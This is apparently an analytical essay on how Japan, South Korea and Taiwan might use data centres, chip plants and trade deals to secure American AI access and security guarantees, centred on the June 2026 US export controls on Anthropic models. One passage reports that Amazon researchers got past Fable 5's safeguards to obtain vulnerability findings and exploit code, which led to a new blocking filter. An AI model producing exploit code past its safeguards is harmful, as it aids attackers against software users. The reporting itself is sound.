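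Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, credited a promise between the two finance ministries. Bessent had said it would take about two weeks, and it took three, which Katayama considered very reasonable, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). Asked about fees, Katayama said the Japanese government had paid nothing. A few days earlier, OpenAI had agreed, in coordination with the US government, to give certain Japanese financial institutions access to its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to a Financial Services Agency transcript of 29 May.

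The same expansion included South Korea. The Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics received access, according to Nam (2026) in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, as did the memory maker SK Hynix.

### The June 2026 export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

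Three days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter requiring a licence for any foreign person to use either version. The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter took effect as soon as it reached the company on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

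The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but about 100 cybersecurity professionals also called for the controls to be lifted, arguing that models like Mythos were good at this work but not uniquely good.

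*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) identifies two ways in which the legal basis for the controls was new. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. Congress was still considering a bill to give it that power. An American customer with employees in Canada sued. If the courts agree that the department exceeded its authority, a future administration might need a new law to impose such controls again.

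On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored that model to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department ended the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

To reach a settlement with the US government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also offered the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Users in allied countries had to wait for this settlement, though their governments had no formal part in the talks.

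OpenAI faced similar pressure and restricted its new model after a government review, according to Japan Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*. A host therefore could not have avoided the problem by choosing another American supplier.

### How Seoul and Tokyo reacted

South Korea's government responded cautiously at first. A science ministry official told Nam that the government was checking the facts and discussing possible responses, with the Office of National Security coordinating. Lim Jong-in of Korea University urged the government to use the country's strength in chip manufacturing to secure continued access. On 17 June, while both models were still offline, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum of understanding with the science ministry.

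Japan's finance minister, Katayama, asked the United States to explain the suspension, ABC Color reported in *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026). According to a journalist's question in a Financial Services Agency transcript of 16 June, Katayama had also posted that the understanding between the two finance ministries was unchanged. Japan was also talking to another possible supplier, though it too was American. On 24 June, according to the agency, Katayama met an executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to hear about CodeMender, an AI product that finds and repairs software flaws. Alphabet planned to release it worldwide at the end of July.

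The order may have affected the two countries differently. Japan had received Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. The journalist who questioned Katayama on 16 June described Japanese institutions as still able to use the technology. But Nam reported that the order had blocked the Korean organisations' access. Both accounts could be right if the Korean organisations had already moved to Mythos 5.

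When the controls ended, Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom expected to regain access, according to 김 (2026) in *미국 정부 앤트로픽 클로드 수출 통제 해제*. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to return Mythos 5 to international Glasswing partners, and the next day it added a note saying that access to both models had been restored. But on 5 July Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that the United States still decided which allies could use the models most capable of cyberattack.

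Neither government acted on Lim's advice. Their reported responses didn't involve chip exports, and both countries belonged to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. The episode therefore doesn't show whether a threat to restrict chip exports would have restored access sooner.

### Did SK Telecom cause the controls?

Wired reported that a dispute over SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, preceded the order. *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, from Tom's Hardware, says the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's Mythos access because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately. The White House did not threaten export controls at that point.

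Financial News (2026) summarised a wider account from the Washington Post. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos. Anthropic then disclosed that it had admitted about 50 more, but did not name them for several days, and officials began to consider export controls. They also discovered that a South Korean telecoms company suspected of ties to China had access.

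SK Telecom denied any such ties. All three of the country's large carriers denied involvement in the ban, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. The public evidence against SK Telecom itself is thin. The company earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. It sold its roughly 6.6% stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom in 2009. The worry seems to have been about its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy. Yet SK Hynix, which belongs to the same group, received Mythos access in the same expansion.

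The reported link is therefore only partly right. Two news organisations, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had a Korean carrier's access revoked, and one named the carrier as SK Telecom. But the revocation came days before the controls, which followed Amazon's report and applied to all foreigners worldwide. The dispute probably made officials less willing to trust Anthropic's judgement when the second problem arose.

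Investment did not protect the Korean companies either. SK Telecom disclosed a further investment in Anthropic on 10 June, according to Telecompaper's *SKT makes additional investment in Anthropic to support AI collaboration*. Samsung and SK Hynix were also shareholders. Even SK Hynix, the leading supplier of high-bandwidth memory, had to wait for the US government to reverse its decision.

### Did the controls breach access parity?

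Leicht calls the Fable episode a "red herring" in debates about parity, because neither British nor American users had access to Fable 5. Parity is meant to protect a host if the US government lets American firms use a model but keeps it from everyone else. Leicht thinks security concerns are unlikely to lead the government to do this with a model on general sale, because a model that every American firm may use without background checks can hardly be too dangerous for allies.

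Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June workshop, however, describes the main international reaction to the episode as alarm that the United States had a "kill switch" over AI models. Brookings's *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the controls as evidence that the risk of depending on a superpower's AI is concrete.

Leicht is right about what happened to Fable 5, but the order itself discriminated against foreigners. It let Americans keep using a model on general sale and required a licence for everyone else, a distinction Leicht thought a government would have little reason to make. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. Access to Mythos 5 did differ in practice, as American organisations began to regain it on 26 June while foreign partners were still waiting on 30 June.

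A company that learns to verify nationality could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. The US government would then face fewer complaints at home and might keep the controls for longer than 18 days. A parity clause would be most useful in that case, but an export control would override it.

### Exchanging data centres for access

Leicht's main proposal for securing access is *compute-for-access*, in which a country hosts data centres in return for guaranteed access to models. The host first finds a site, speeds up the permits and guarantees electricity, perhaps at a subsidised price. An American AI or cloud company pays for the buildings and chips, and signs a contract to supply its frontier models to the host's market on terms at least as good as those in the American market. The new data centre also eases the shortage of compute that might otherwise lead companies to serve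 foreign customers last.

How quickly a host can build data centres matters more than how generous its offer is. Leicht's benchmark for building a big data centre is 18 to 24 months, and a host that took four years would have little to offer. Leicht thinks a host that could provide about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, within one to two years could ask for parity. AI companies have other reasons to build abroad, such as local opposition to data centres in the United States and the risk of keeping all their capacity in one country. Hosting could be a heavy burden for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan because their factories need the same electricity.

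The host can enforce the contract by controlling the power supply. If the company withholds its models, the host can cut the electricity and leave the company's expensive chips idle. Suppose the company has invested $40 billion and could gain $5 billion by diverting its compute to other customers. It would lose more than it gained by breaking the contract. But if the investment loses a fifth of its original value each year, only $8 billion is left after four years, and the threat is much weaker. The host would therefore need the company to keep installing new chips. The company will want good terms before it invests so much in a site where a foreign government can cut the power.

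Electricity gives the host no direct leverage over the US government, which can order the company to stop. Leicht expects the deal to help indirectly, because Anthropic and Nvidia would have contracts and data centres to lose and so would lobby for allies to be exempt. This is plausible, but American companies can also lobby in the other direction. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the Fable findings to the administration personally, even though Amazon had invested about $13 billion in Anthropic.

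Leicht knows of no country that has completed such a deal, and does not think the United Arab Emirates was in a position to ask for one, because it was hard enough to persuade the US government to allow chip exports. Chatham House, the British think tank, argues however that the Emirates used their capital and energy to win substantial concessions, including access to advanced models. A country with factories that few others have should be able to ask for more than either account describes, because the United States could not get what it offers from an energy exporter.

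### Why Leicht prefers deals with companies

Leicht would rather see host countries negotiate with AI companies than with the US government, because a government can bring unrelated disputes into the talks. According to Leicht, the Technology Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which included data centres, ran into trouble when the American side raised food safety standards. A company mainly wants computing capacity, so it has fewer other demands, and once it signs a contract, it becomes an advocate in Washington.

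The British case also shows a weakness in this advice. OpenAI pulled back from its part of the plan, citing copyright rules and energy prices, and it partly withdrew from a similar project in Norway, which Microsoft took over. Because these companies often change their plans, a host would need penalties in the contract as well as a shared interest.

Japan's experience suggests that whether a government or a company is the better partner depends on the type of access. Japan obtained access to Mythos through a promise from the US Treasury, and Katayama described the American government as taking the lead even though Anthropic is a private company. No company could have promised as much on its own, because officials were reviewing who could use the model. Leicht accepts that data centres matter less for access to restricted models. That access would depend mostly on common security standards,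 including scrutiny of a firm's links with China, and the US government would probably set those standards.

A host therefore has reason to seek both a contract with a company for models on general sale and an understanding between governments for restricted ones. Chatham House recommends that bilateral agreements also specify when either side may suspend them. Such a clause might have helped in June, when Anthropic received a letter that gave no details of the security concern and allies had to ask what had happened.

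### Price rises, rationing and cut-off

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht distinguishes three risks for a country that buys its AI from abroad, each with its own remedy. The mildest is that a supplier raises its prices or stops offering its best model on the old terms. The remedy is to keep suppliers in competition, so a host country should avoid data centres that can serve only one developer's models and build its software so that it can replace one model with another.

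The next risk is rationing, which Leicht compares to the behaviour of the oil cartel OPEC. A company or government could limit exports to raise prices, or to keep chips for domestic users or for training a new model. It could also blame a technical shortage that the customer could not check. Customers cannot stockpile answers from an AI model the way oil importers can store oil. A host can reduce this risk by buying from data centres in several countries and having enough of its own to keep essential services running.

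The gravest risk is a complete cut-off of access, which Leicht compares to Russia's use of energy exports. Leicht thinks a supplier would rarely do this because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and the company's business. Full protection would require a country to build independent models and data centres, which Leicht argues would bankrupt it before the emergency came. It would be cheaper to protect the most sensitive uses with secure data centres and special national security contracts, and to keep access to a somewhat weaker model from a dependable ally.

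The June controls do not fit neatly into these categories. They cut off access only briefly, to two models from one company, and customers could still use older ones. They therefore did far less harm to the United States than the complete break Leicht had in mind would have done, which makes them easier to repeat. They also showed the limits of buying from several suppliers. Japan could turn to OpenAI or Google if Anthropic raised its prices, but the US government has authority over all three.

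### Open-weight models as a fallback

The strongest protection against a cut-off may be an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes its weights so that anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best public closed models. In May, Leicht had estimated that developers that follow the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek, were six to nine months behind it.

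A free model that is only months old leaves a host better off without a deal. By the earlier calculation, a three-month delay does very little harm at today's growth rates, so a host should not give up much of its industrial leverage for ordinary commercial access alone. The same delay would do far more harm in an industrial explosion. Leicht objects to relying on models that follow the frontier because they are least adequate when a few months' lead matters most.

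Trusted partners and American agencies may also have better models than the public can buy, as they did with Mythos. A host whose banks face attackers with strong AI may need those models more than a slightly better chatbot. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, but Anthropic says the technique exposed only routine abilities, so the result does not show that Kimi can substitute for Mythos.

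The gap could also widen. Some open-weight developers improve their models by *distillation*, which means training them on a more capable model's answers. American companies have good reason to prevent this because it gives them less time to recover their research costs. Leicht therefore expects stricter checks on customers. Chinese developers might also stop publishing their best models once foreign users depended on them. Models already downloaded would still run but would fall further behind.

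Running any AI model for a whole economy takes chips as well as weights. A host with plenty of chips and an open-weight model could get through a long cut-off, while one that rented its computing from American cloud companies could lose its models and its computing together. A guaranteed chip allocation may therefore be a better demand than it first appears, because it would let the host run open-weight models, which are free.

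### National models

Noetra is Japan's largest effort to build its own AI for industry. A government agency selected the project, and 44 companies and organisations have invested in it. It is developing models for robots, factories, transport and other physical systems. Its planned data centre will have about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Brookings. Relying on these chips leaves the project exposed to American export controls.

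Noetra's planned chip total is also small by frontier standards. Leicht's rough guess is that a frontier model built jointly by allies would need around 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin. Noetra plans to have less than 1% as many chips. Even if each Rubin chip did the work of three Blackwells, Noetra would have less than 3% of the computing power.

But Noetra can be useful without matching the best general models. Japanese manufacturers have decades of factory and machine data that American developers cannot easily reproduce. Companies could train a shared model on this data without sending the raw data outside their plants. Brookings sees the best opportunities in hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where customers care who controls the software and may refuse a cheaper Chinese product. A good Japanese robot model could also strengthen Japan's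 negotiating position, since American companies would want to use it.

South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project supports competing groups of domestic firms. Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. The science ministry counts eight such models from South Korea in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Eight is impressive for a country with far fewer resources, but Brookings considers the Korean models weaker than the best American and Chinese ones. Lim thinks it would be extremely difficult for them to replace the global leaders, and values the project more for supporting Korea's AI industry and skills.

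Leicht worries mainly about the politics of national models. A government that has paid for one may make its own offices and companies use it, even when a foreign model is better. Leicht jokes that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of meetings trying to log in to a domestic substitute for Zoom, then telephone each other instead. Forcing exporters such as Hyundai or Toyota to design cars with second-rate AI would do more damage. Leicht would give national developers limited support and let them compete with imports, which would keep a fallback available without forcing anyone to use it before it was needed.

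## Technology sharing, ownership and market access

Access to an American model lets a host's companies use AI, but it does not settle who owns what the AI helps them make. A host could also ask for four other things, none of which guarantees the rest: the right to use AI-made designs, the know-how to produce them without the leader, ownership of the factories and robots, and tariff-free sales in the leader's market.

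### An American AI in Nagoya

Suppose a Japanese company makes industrial robots at a plant in Nagoya. It hires an American AI company, whose model redesigns the robot and the production line, and the plant's output triples.

The new design may be impossible to patent if no person contributed enough to count as its inventor, because courts in the United States and Japan have held that an AI system cannot be one. The contract between the two companies would then largely determine who has rights to the design. AI companies' business terms have usually left customers the rights to a model's output but barred them from using it to build competing AI. The Japanese company could therefore probably make the new robot, but it might be unable to stop a rival in Ohio from getting a similar design from the same model.

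The right to a design is worth less if nobody at the plant understands the design. Suppose an AI in a Virginia data centre adjusts the production line every hour and the connection fails. The engineers still have the drawings, but they may not know why a part has a certain shape or how to correct a rising defect rate. To work without the leading country, they would need the control software, the test results behind the main design choices, and permission to give all of this to another AI model. The company could test its independence by disconnecting the AI for a month to see whether the plant still ran.

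The plant's sensors record which welds fail and how each machine behaves before it breaks down. The Japanese company may own these records and still lose much of their value if it lets the AI company train on them, because the improved model can then help every other robot maker. The Japanese company also could not undo the training later, so it would do better to let the AI use the data only in Nagoya.

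Trade agreements can limit how far governments protect factory records. South Korea promised to make it easier to move data across borders, according to the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025). The promise does not mention factory records, but it could make it harder for South Korea to defend a rule that keeps them in the country.

### Who would keep the profit?

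Suppose the redesign raises the plant's yearly sales from $100 million to $300 million and its profit from $10 million to $60 million, before tax, tariffs and payments to the AI company. The table shows how five arrangements would divide that $60 million, with a Japanese corporate tax rate of about 30%.

| Arrangement | Stays in Japan | Goes to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese owner pays a fixed AI fee of $5 million | $55 million | $5 million |
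| Same fee, plus a 15% tariff on the half of sales made in America | $32.5 million | $27.5 million |
| Japanese owner pays a royalty of 10% of sales | $30 million | $30 million |
| American owner pays Japanese tax on the profit | $18 million | $42 million |
| American owner also charges the plant a 10% royalty | $9 million | $51 million |

Wages stay in Japan in every case. The tariff row assumes that the Japanese company bears the whole cost, although American customers would pay part of it if robots were scarce. In the last row, the American owner reduces its Japanese tax by charging its own plant for the design, so taxing foreign-owned factories would raise less than the headline rate suggests.

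An American buyer would also have paid for the plant. The price would be $100 million at ten times the plant's old profit, or $600 million at ten times its new profit. The new profit would repay the lower price in less than three years. A Japanese owner who sold before trying the AI could accept that lower price and lose most of the gain to the buyer.

Ownership of the robots matters even more if they build more robots. Suppose the number of robots doubles every year, and the AI company takes a fifth of the new robots that the Japanese company's robots build and keeps all those that its own build. The Japanese company's share of the total then falls by a tenth each year, to 35% after ten years. It would still have about 360 times as many robots as it started with, so it might think the contract is a good one. If the AI company took a fifth of the robots only once, at the start, the Japanese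 company's share would stay at 80%.

### Japan's $550 billion

Allies promised most of the money in their 2025 and 2026 agreements with the United States, even though it may need their factories. Japan pledged $550 billion for projects in America in return for lower tariffs, under a *Memorandum of Understanding* that the two governments signed on 4 September 2025.

The US Commerce Secretary chairs the committee that recommends projects, and the president chooses among them. Japanese officials take part only in a separate consultation committee. The US government or its appointees manage the company that holds each investment. Japan may refuse to fund a project, but it then gives up interest until the United States has received extra cash equal to the amount Japan withheld. The president may also raise tariffs on Japanese goods.

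The division of cash depends on how much each project earns. For a $10 billion plant with a 20-year life and an interest rate of 5%, Japan is due $500 million of capital and $500 million of interest in the first year. The two countries split the cash equally until Japan has received this $1 billion, and the United States then receives 90% of anything beyond that. If the plant has $3 billion to distribute, Japan receives $1.1 billion and the United States $1.9 billion. If it has $1.6 billion, each receives $800 million, and Japan must wait for the remaining $200 million. Japan is therefore repaid on schedule only if the project earns at least twice what Japan is due.

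These terms are better for Japan than those the White House first announced, though most of the cash would still go to the United States. CSIS's *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal* notes that in July 2025 the White House said America would keep 90% of the profits. Japan's chief negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, denied that the country was simply handing over money. *Have the Japanese turned investment lemons into investment project lemonade?* (2025) quotes him as saying that Japan would earn interest on its loans and fees on its guarantees. That is true if the projects succeed, but lenders also bear losses if they fail.

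The Japan Times (2025) reported that Akazawa also said Japan could not finance projects that broke its laws or had nothing to do with Japan. The memorandum supports the first limit. Its only support for the second is a clause giving preference to Japanese suppliers where feasible. The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations, and either government may end it by written notice.

Energy dominated the first projects. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) lists $33.3 billion for gas-fired power, $2.1 billion for oil exports and $600 million for synthetic diamonds in the February 2026 batch. The first chip project followed in October. Japan's public lenders will support a plant of about $10 billion in New York state for the American manufacturer GlobalFoundries, according to Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026). Tokyo Electron is expected to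 sell it equipment, and the Japanese chipmaker Renesas plans to buy some of its output. Some of Japan's money will therefore return as orders, but the plant will belong to the American side.

### South Korea's $350 billion

South Korea won more protection. It pledged $200 billion in investment and $150 billion for shipbuilding, and the United States cut its general tariff on Korean goods from 25% to 15%. Seoul need not provide more than $20 billion of the investment in any year, so the $200 billion could take ten years, and it may ask for changes if the payments threaten to destabilise the won. KEI's *U.S., South Korea Move to Lock In Lower Tariff Rate* adds that the fund is to support only projects that can guarantee repayment of the principal.

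For chips, the White House fact sheet offers South Korea tariff terms no less favourable than those in any future agreement covering at least as much chip trade. Taiwan is the obvious comparison. Stan (2026) points out in *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows* that the clause protects Samsung and SK Hynix against a disadvantage but does not exempt them from tariffs. The US government also decides which agreement counts as comparable.

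On 12 March 2026, the Korean parliament passed a law to carry out the deal, but the two governments had announced no projects by May, according to CNAS's *Invested Allies* (2026). In September, South Korea's industry minister hoped to settle the remaining issues on the first project that month, according to The Korea Times' *Chip tariff talks with US based on understanding Korea won't be disadvantaged* (2026).

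### Taiwan's chip quotas

Under a January 2026 agreement with the United States, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion there, and Taiwan's government is to provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment, according to the US Commerce Department's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. In return, the United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to no more than 15%.

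A company building an American chip plant may import up to 2.5 times its planned capacity without paying any future chip tariff. Once the plant is complete, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company building a plant for 10,000 wafers a month could therefore import 25,000 a month during construction and 15,000 afterwards. It could still supply American customers with 25,000 tariff-free wafers a month, but the new plant would make 10,000 of them. To keep importing 25,000 without tariffs, the company would have to start another plant with a capacity of at least 4,000.

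Focus Taiwan reported in January that the two sides still had to agree on the final rates and quotas. In June, according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026), Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, wanted to settle them before any wider chip tariff took effect and said that until then the tariff should be delayed as long as possible.

The agreement leaves Taiwanese companies in a much stronger position than the Japanese lenders. TSMC will own its American plants, choose what to make in them and keep the profits. If the Nagoya company built a second plant in Ohio on Taiwan's terms, it would still own the robots, whereas on Japan's terms, Japan would finance a plant that an American company or the US government controlled.

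### After the Supreme Court ruling

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs, which the president had imposed on individual countries under emergency powers. All three hosts had negotiated to reduce these general tariffs. The administration soon began to replace them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices.

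In July the United States announced a tariff of up to 12.5% on South Korea and other countries over forced labour, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) reported a 10% rate for certain Taiwanese goods. On 25 November the US Trade Representative found that 14 economies had excess manufacturing capacity and proposed further tariffs. For Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, the proposal would keep total tariffs within the agreed 15% ceiling. The proposal is not final, and hearings start on 25 January 2027.

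Japan's government expressed regret and denied having excess capacity, while South Korea's said it would carry out its side of the deal (詹, 2026, *美301條款調查東亞兩國也遭殃！ 日本表遺憾 韓國則這麼說*). The ruling had changed the legal basis of the tariffs, but the hosts could still expect to pay about as much.

The November proposal leaves out cars and chips because they already face national-security tariffs under another law (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*). The chip tariff is 25%, but it exempts chips for American data centres. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that companies producing in America would pay no chip tariff and that others should expect one (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lutnick*).

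South Korea's 15% tariff rate also looks less secure than the agreement suggested. The US Trade Representative warned that the rate could rise to 25% unless talks eased its concerns about Korean chip expansion (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*). Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won (about $300 billion) for new plants in the southwest of the country. President Lee Jae Myung replied that the world had too few chips, not too many, and the state of the memory market gave him a good case.

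The US has sometimes undermined its own aims. Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK Hynix, dropped plans for two memory plants in New York, worth about $45 billion, after struggling to get US permission to ship equipment to its factory in China. Meanwhile, the US government was threatening SK Hynix with higher tariffs unless it built more in America.

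### What the hosts received in technology

The Japanese memorandum and the American fact sheets on South Korea and Taiwan contain no promise of frontier models, AI chips or shared ownership of AI-made designs. The governments negotiated mainly over market access, which Japan, South Korea and Taiwan received in exchange for investment.

Technology sharing appears mostly in separate research agreements. In October 2025, Japan and the United States signed the *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, and South Korea announced a deal of the same name. In March 2026, the American laboratory Argonne, Japan's research institute RIKEN, Fujitsu and Nvidia agreed to develop computing designs together, according to ExecutiveGov. This work could give Japanese engineers know-how, but it does not guarantee Japanese companies any model or chip.

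South Korea's clearest technological gain was in nuclear technology. The United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and supported a process leading to civil uranium enrichment. Taiwan, by contrast, agreed to make it easier for Americans to invest in Taiwanese chip and AI companies, which gives the United States a way to gain access to Taiwan's technology.

AI access may be missing from the agreements because all three governments had settled their main terms by January 2026, before Anthropic restricted Mythos in April and the export controls came in June. They had little reason to bargain for access to models that anyone could then buy. The agreements are therefore poor evidence of what a host could obtain for its factories now.

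### Weakness or the price of market access?

An investment costs much less than a gift of the same size, so the size of the pledges makes the hosts look weaker than they are. Trade between South Korea and the United States came to $240 billion in 2024, according to CNAS. If half of that was Korean exports, cutting the tariff by ten percentage points would save up to $12 billion a year. If the $200 billion fund earned two percentage points less than Korea could earn elsewhere, it would cost $4 billion a year once all the money was invested. On those assumptions South Korea made a good deal, but losing a quarter of the fund, or $50 billion, would cancel more than four years of tariff savings.

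But the United States created the higher tariff that it then agreed to reduce. A tariff threat helps the leader only if the tariff would hurt the host more than the leader. In the earlier bargaining example, the leader would produce 60 units alone and the host 10, and an agreement would give them 75 and 25. Suppose the leader threatens a tariff that would last until they agree, and under it the host would lose 10 units and the leader 2. The division then becomes 79 and 21. If each would lose 6 units, the division stays at 75 and 25.

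The data-centre exemption fits this pattern. A tariff on the chips that American AI companies need would raise their costs during a shortage, so the government exempted those chips. It has instead threatened tariffs on Korean goods in general, which would spread American losses more widely. The hosts appear to have a strong bargaining position in AI chips and memory but a weak one in the rest of their trade, and they negotiated over both at once.

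These allies also rely on American military protection. The Korean fact sheet covers tariffs, investment and the US defence commitment together, so nobody can tell how much of the money paid for market access alone. South Korea passed its investment law about three weeks after the court struck down the reciprocal tariffs. It may have feared replacement tariffs, the tariffs on cars and chips, or a dispute with the United States. Whatever the reason, the pledges do not show that South Korea's memory plants had little value to the United States.

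### Keeping ownership at home

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht advises countries without frontier AI to hold on to industries that will stay scarce as AI improves, such as Korean memory, Taiwanese chips and Japanese manufacturing skills. Leicht recommends that governments defend these positions and use the best American AI to strengthen them. None of the positions will last forever, Leicht adds, but their income would help a country find its next one.

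A country can defend such an industry by screening foreign purchases. Japan already reviews foreign investment in sensitive sectors, including industrial robots. The government could stop an American AI company from buying the Nagoya plant cheaply before the owner learned what AI could do for the plant. It could also approve the purchase on condition that the plant kept its engineers and supplied Japanese customers first.

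Making factories ready for AI may protect their owners better than a ban on selling them. If a plant has good sensors, digital drawings and machines that software can control, its owner can try several AI systems and measure the gain. The owner can then sell the plant at a price that reflects the higher profit, or keep it and switch to another AI company if the first raises its fee. Small suppliers might need public help, since they often lack the money and staff to prepare.

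A host country can sometimes secure supply without owning the factory. Japan is providing up to 159 billion yen to the Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor for production in Niigata and Toyama, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Up to 159 B. Yen in Aid* (2026). The company must supply Japanese customers first if chips run short, but most of the profit can still go abroad.

Leicht's objection to forcing manufacturers to use domestic AI applies here too. Leicht adds that a government that does this ends up having to protect the manufacturers as well. A Nagoya plant using weaker AI would remain Japanese-owned but might lose its customers. The case for domestic ownership is therefore strongest when the host country lets its factories use foreign AI freely.

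Taiwan goes further by limiting what its own companies may take abroad. As officials described it in late 2025, the "N-2" rule allows a chipmaker's overseas plants to use only processes at least two generations older than its newest at home. The first plants to use each new process, and the engineers who make it work, therefore stay in Taiwan. TSMC still plans to make 2-nanometre chips in Arizona, so the rule delays the transfer but doesn't prevent it.

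### Would restrictions speed up replacement?

The main objection to such restrictions is that they give the leader more reason to build its own plants. If the American government cannot get the newest process from TSMC, it may pay Intel or Samsung to develop a rival process. It may also raise tariffs on companies that keep production in their home countries, as it has threatened to do with South Korea.

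However, the United States was already trying to bring chipmaking back. According to the Commerce Department, the US share of world wafer production fell from 37% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024. The United States wants to reverse that decline whether or not Taiwan restricts exports of know-how. A restriction backfires only if it leads the United States to replace the host sooner than it would have with the host's help. Suppose the leader could replace a host in five years with the host's help, but would normally need ten years alone. If the restriction prompts a crash programme that takes seven years, the host has still gained two years.

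The leader also needs workers from the host to build its new plants. In September 2025, American immigration officers detained about 300 Korean workers at a Hyundai-LG plant in Georgia, and several Korean companies paused or delayed investments, according to CNAS. A host that stopped sending engineers could delay American projects even if it kept selling the same machines.

The restriction probably gains Taiwan time, because chip plants are slow to build even with TSMC's full help. The Nagoya company would gain less time, since robot factories are quicker to build and Chinese firms already make many of the parts. If Japan kept the company's designs and engineers at home, American customers could soon buy elsewhere. The company would do better to let the AI in, keep its shares and its data, and sell as many robots as possible while they were scarce.

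## Security guarantees in return for production

Keeping know-how at home can give a host a few more years of bargaining power. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan might want to use some of it to seek military protection, since all three have nuclear-armed rivals nearby. A *security guarantee* is a promise by one state to help defend another against attack. Some guarantees bind the protector much more tightly than others.

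### From treaties to deliberate ambiguity

| Form of protection | Who has it | What the United States has promised | How it could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence treaty | Japan, South Korea | To act against an armed attack, by its own constitutional procedures | One year's notice, or doing too little in a crisis |
| Troops in the host country | Japan, South Korea | Nothing extra, but an attack would probably kill Americans | Over months, in plain view |
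| Arms and military technology | All three | Particular weapons, often years later | Delay, or refusal of spare parts and software |
| Deliberate ambiguity | Taiwan | Nothing about whether it would fight | A change of tone |

Even America's defense treaties do not make its entry into a war automatic, because each government decides for itself how to respond. American troops stationed in allied countries partly make up for this, because a president could hardly stay out of a Korean war that had killed American soldiers in its first hours.

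The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980, on one year's notice, after recognising the government in Beijing. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 still requires the United States to help Taiwan arm itself, but American governments deliberately leave open whether they would fight, so neither China nor Taiwan can be sure what the United States would do in a war.

Japan and South Korea already have US security guarantees and want to keep them, while Taiwan would have to obtain one. A new treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and the United States does not formally recognise Taiwan as a country. Taiwan's realistic aims are more arms, closer military cooperation and clearer statements of support.

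### Abandonment, entrapment and autonomy

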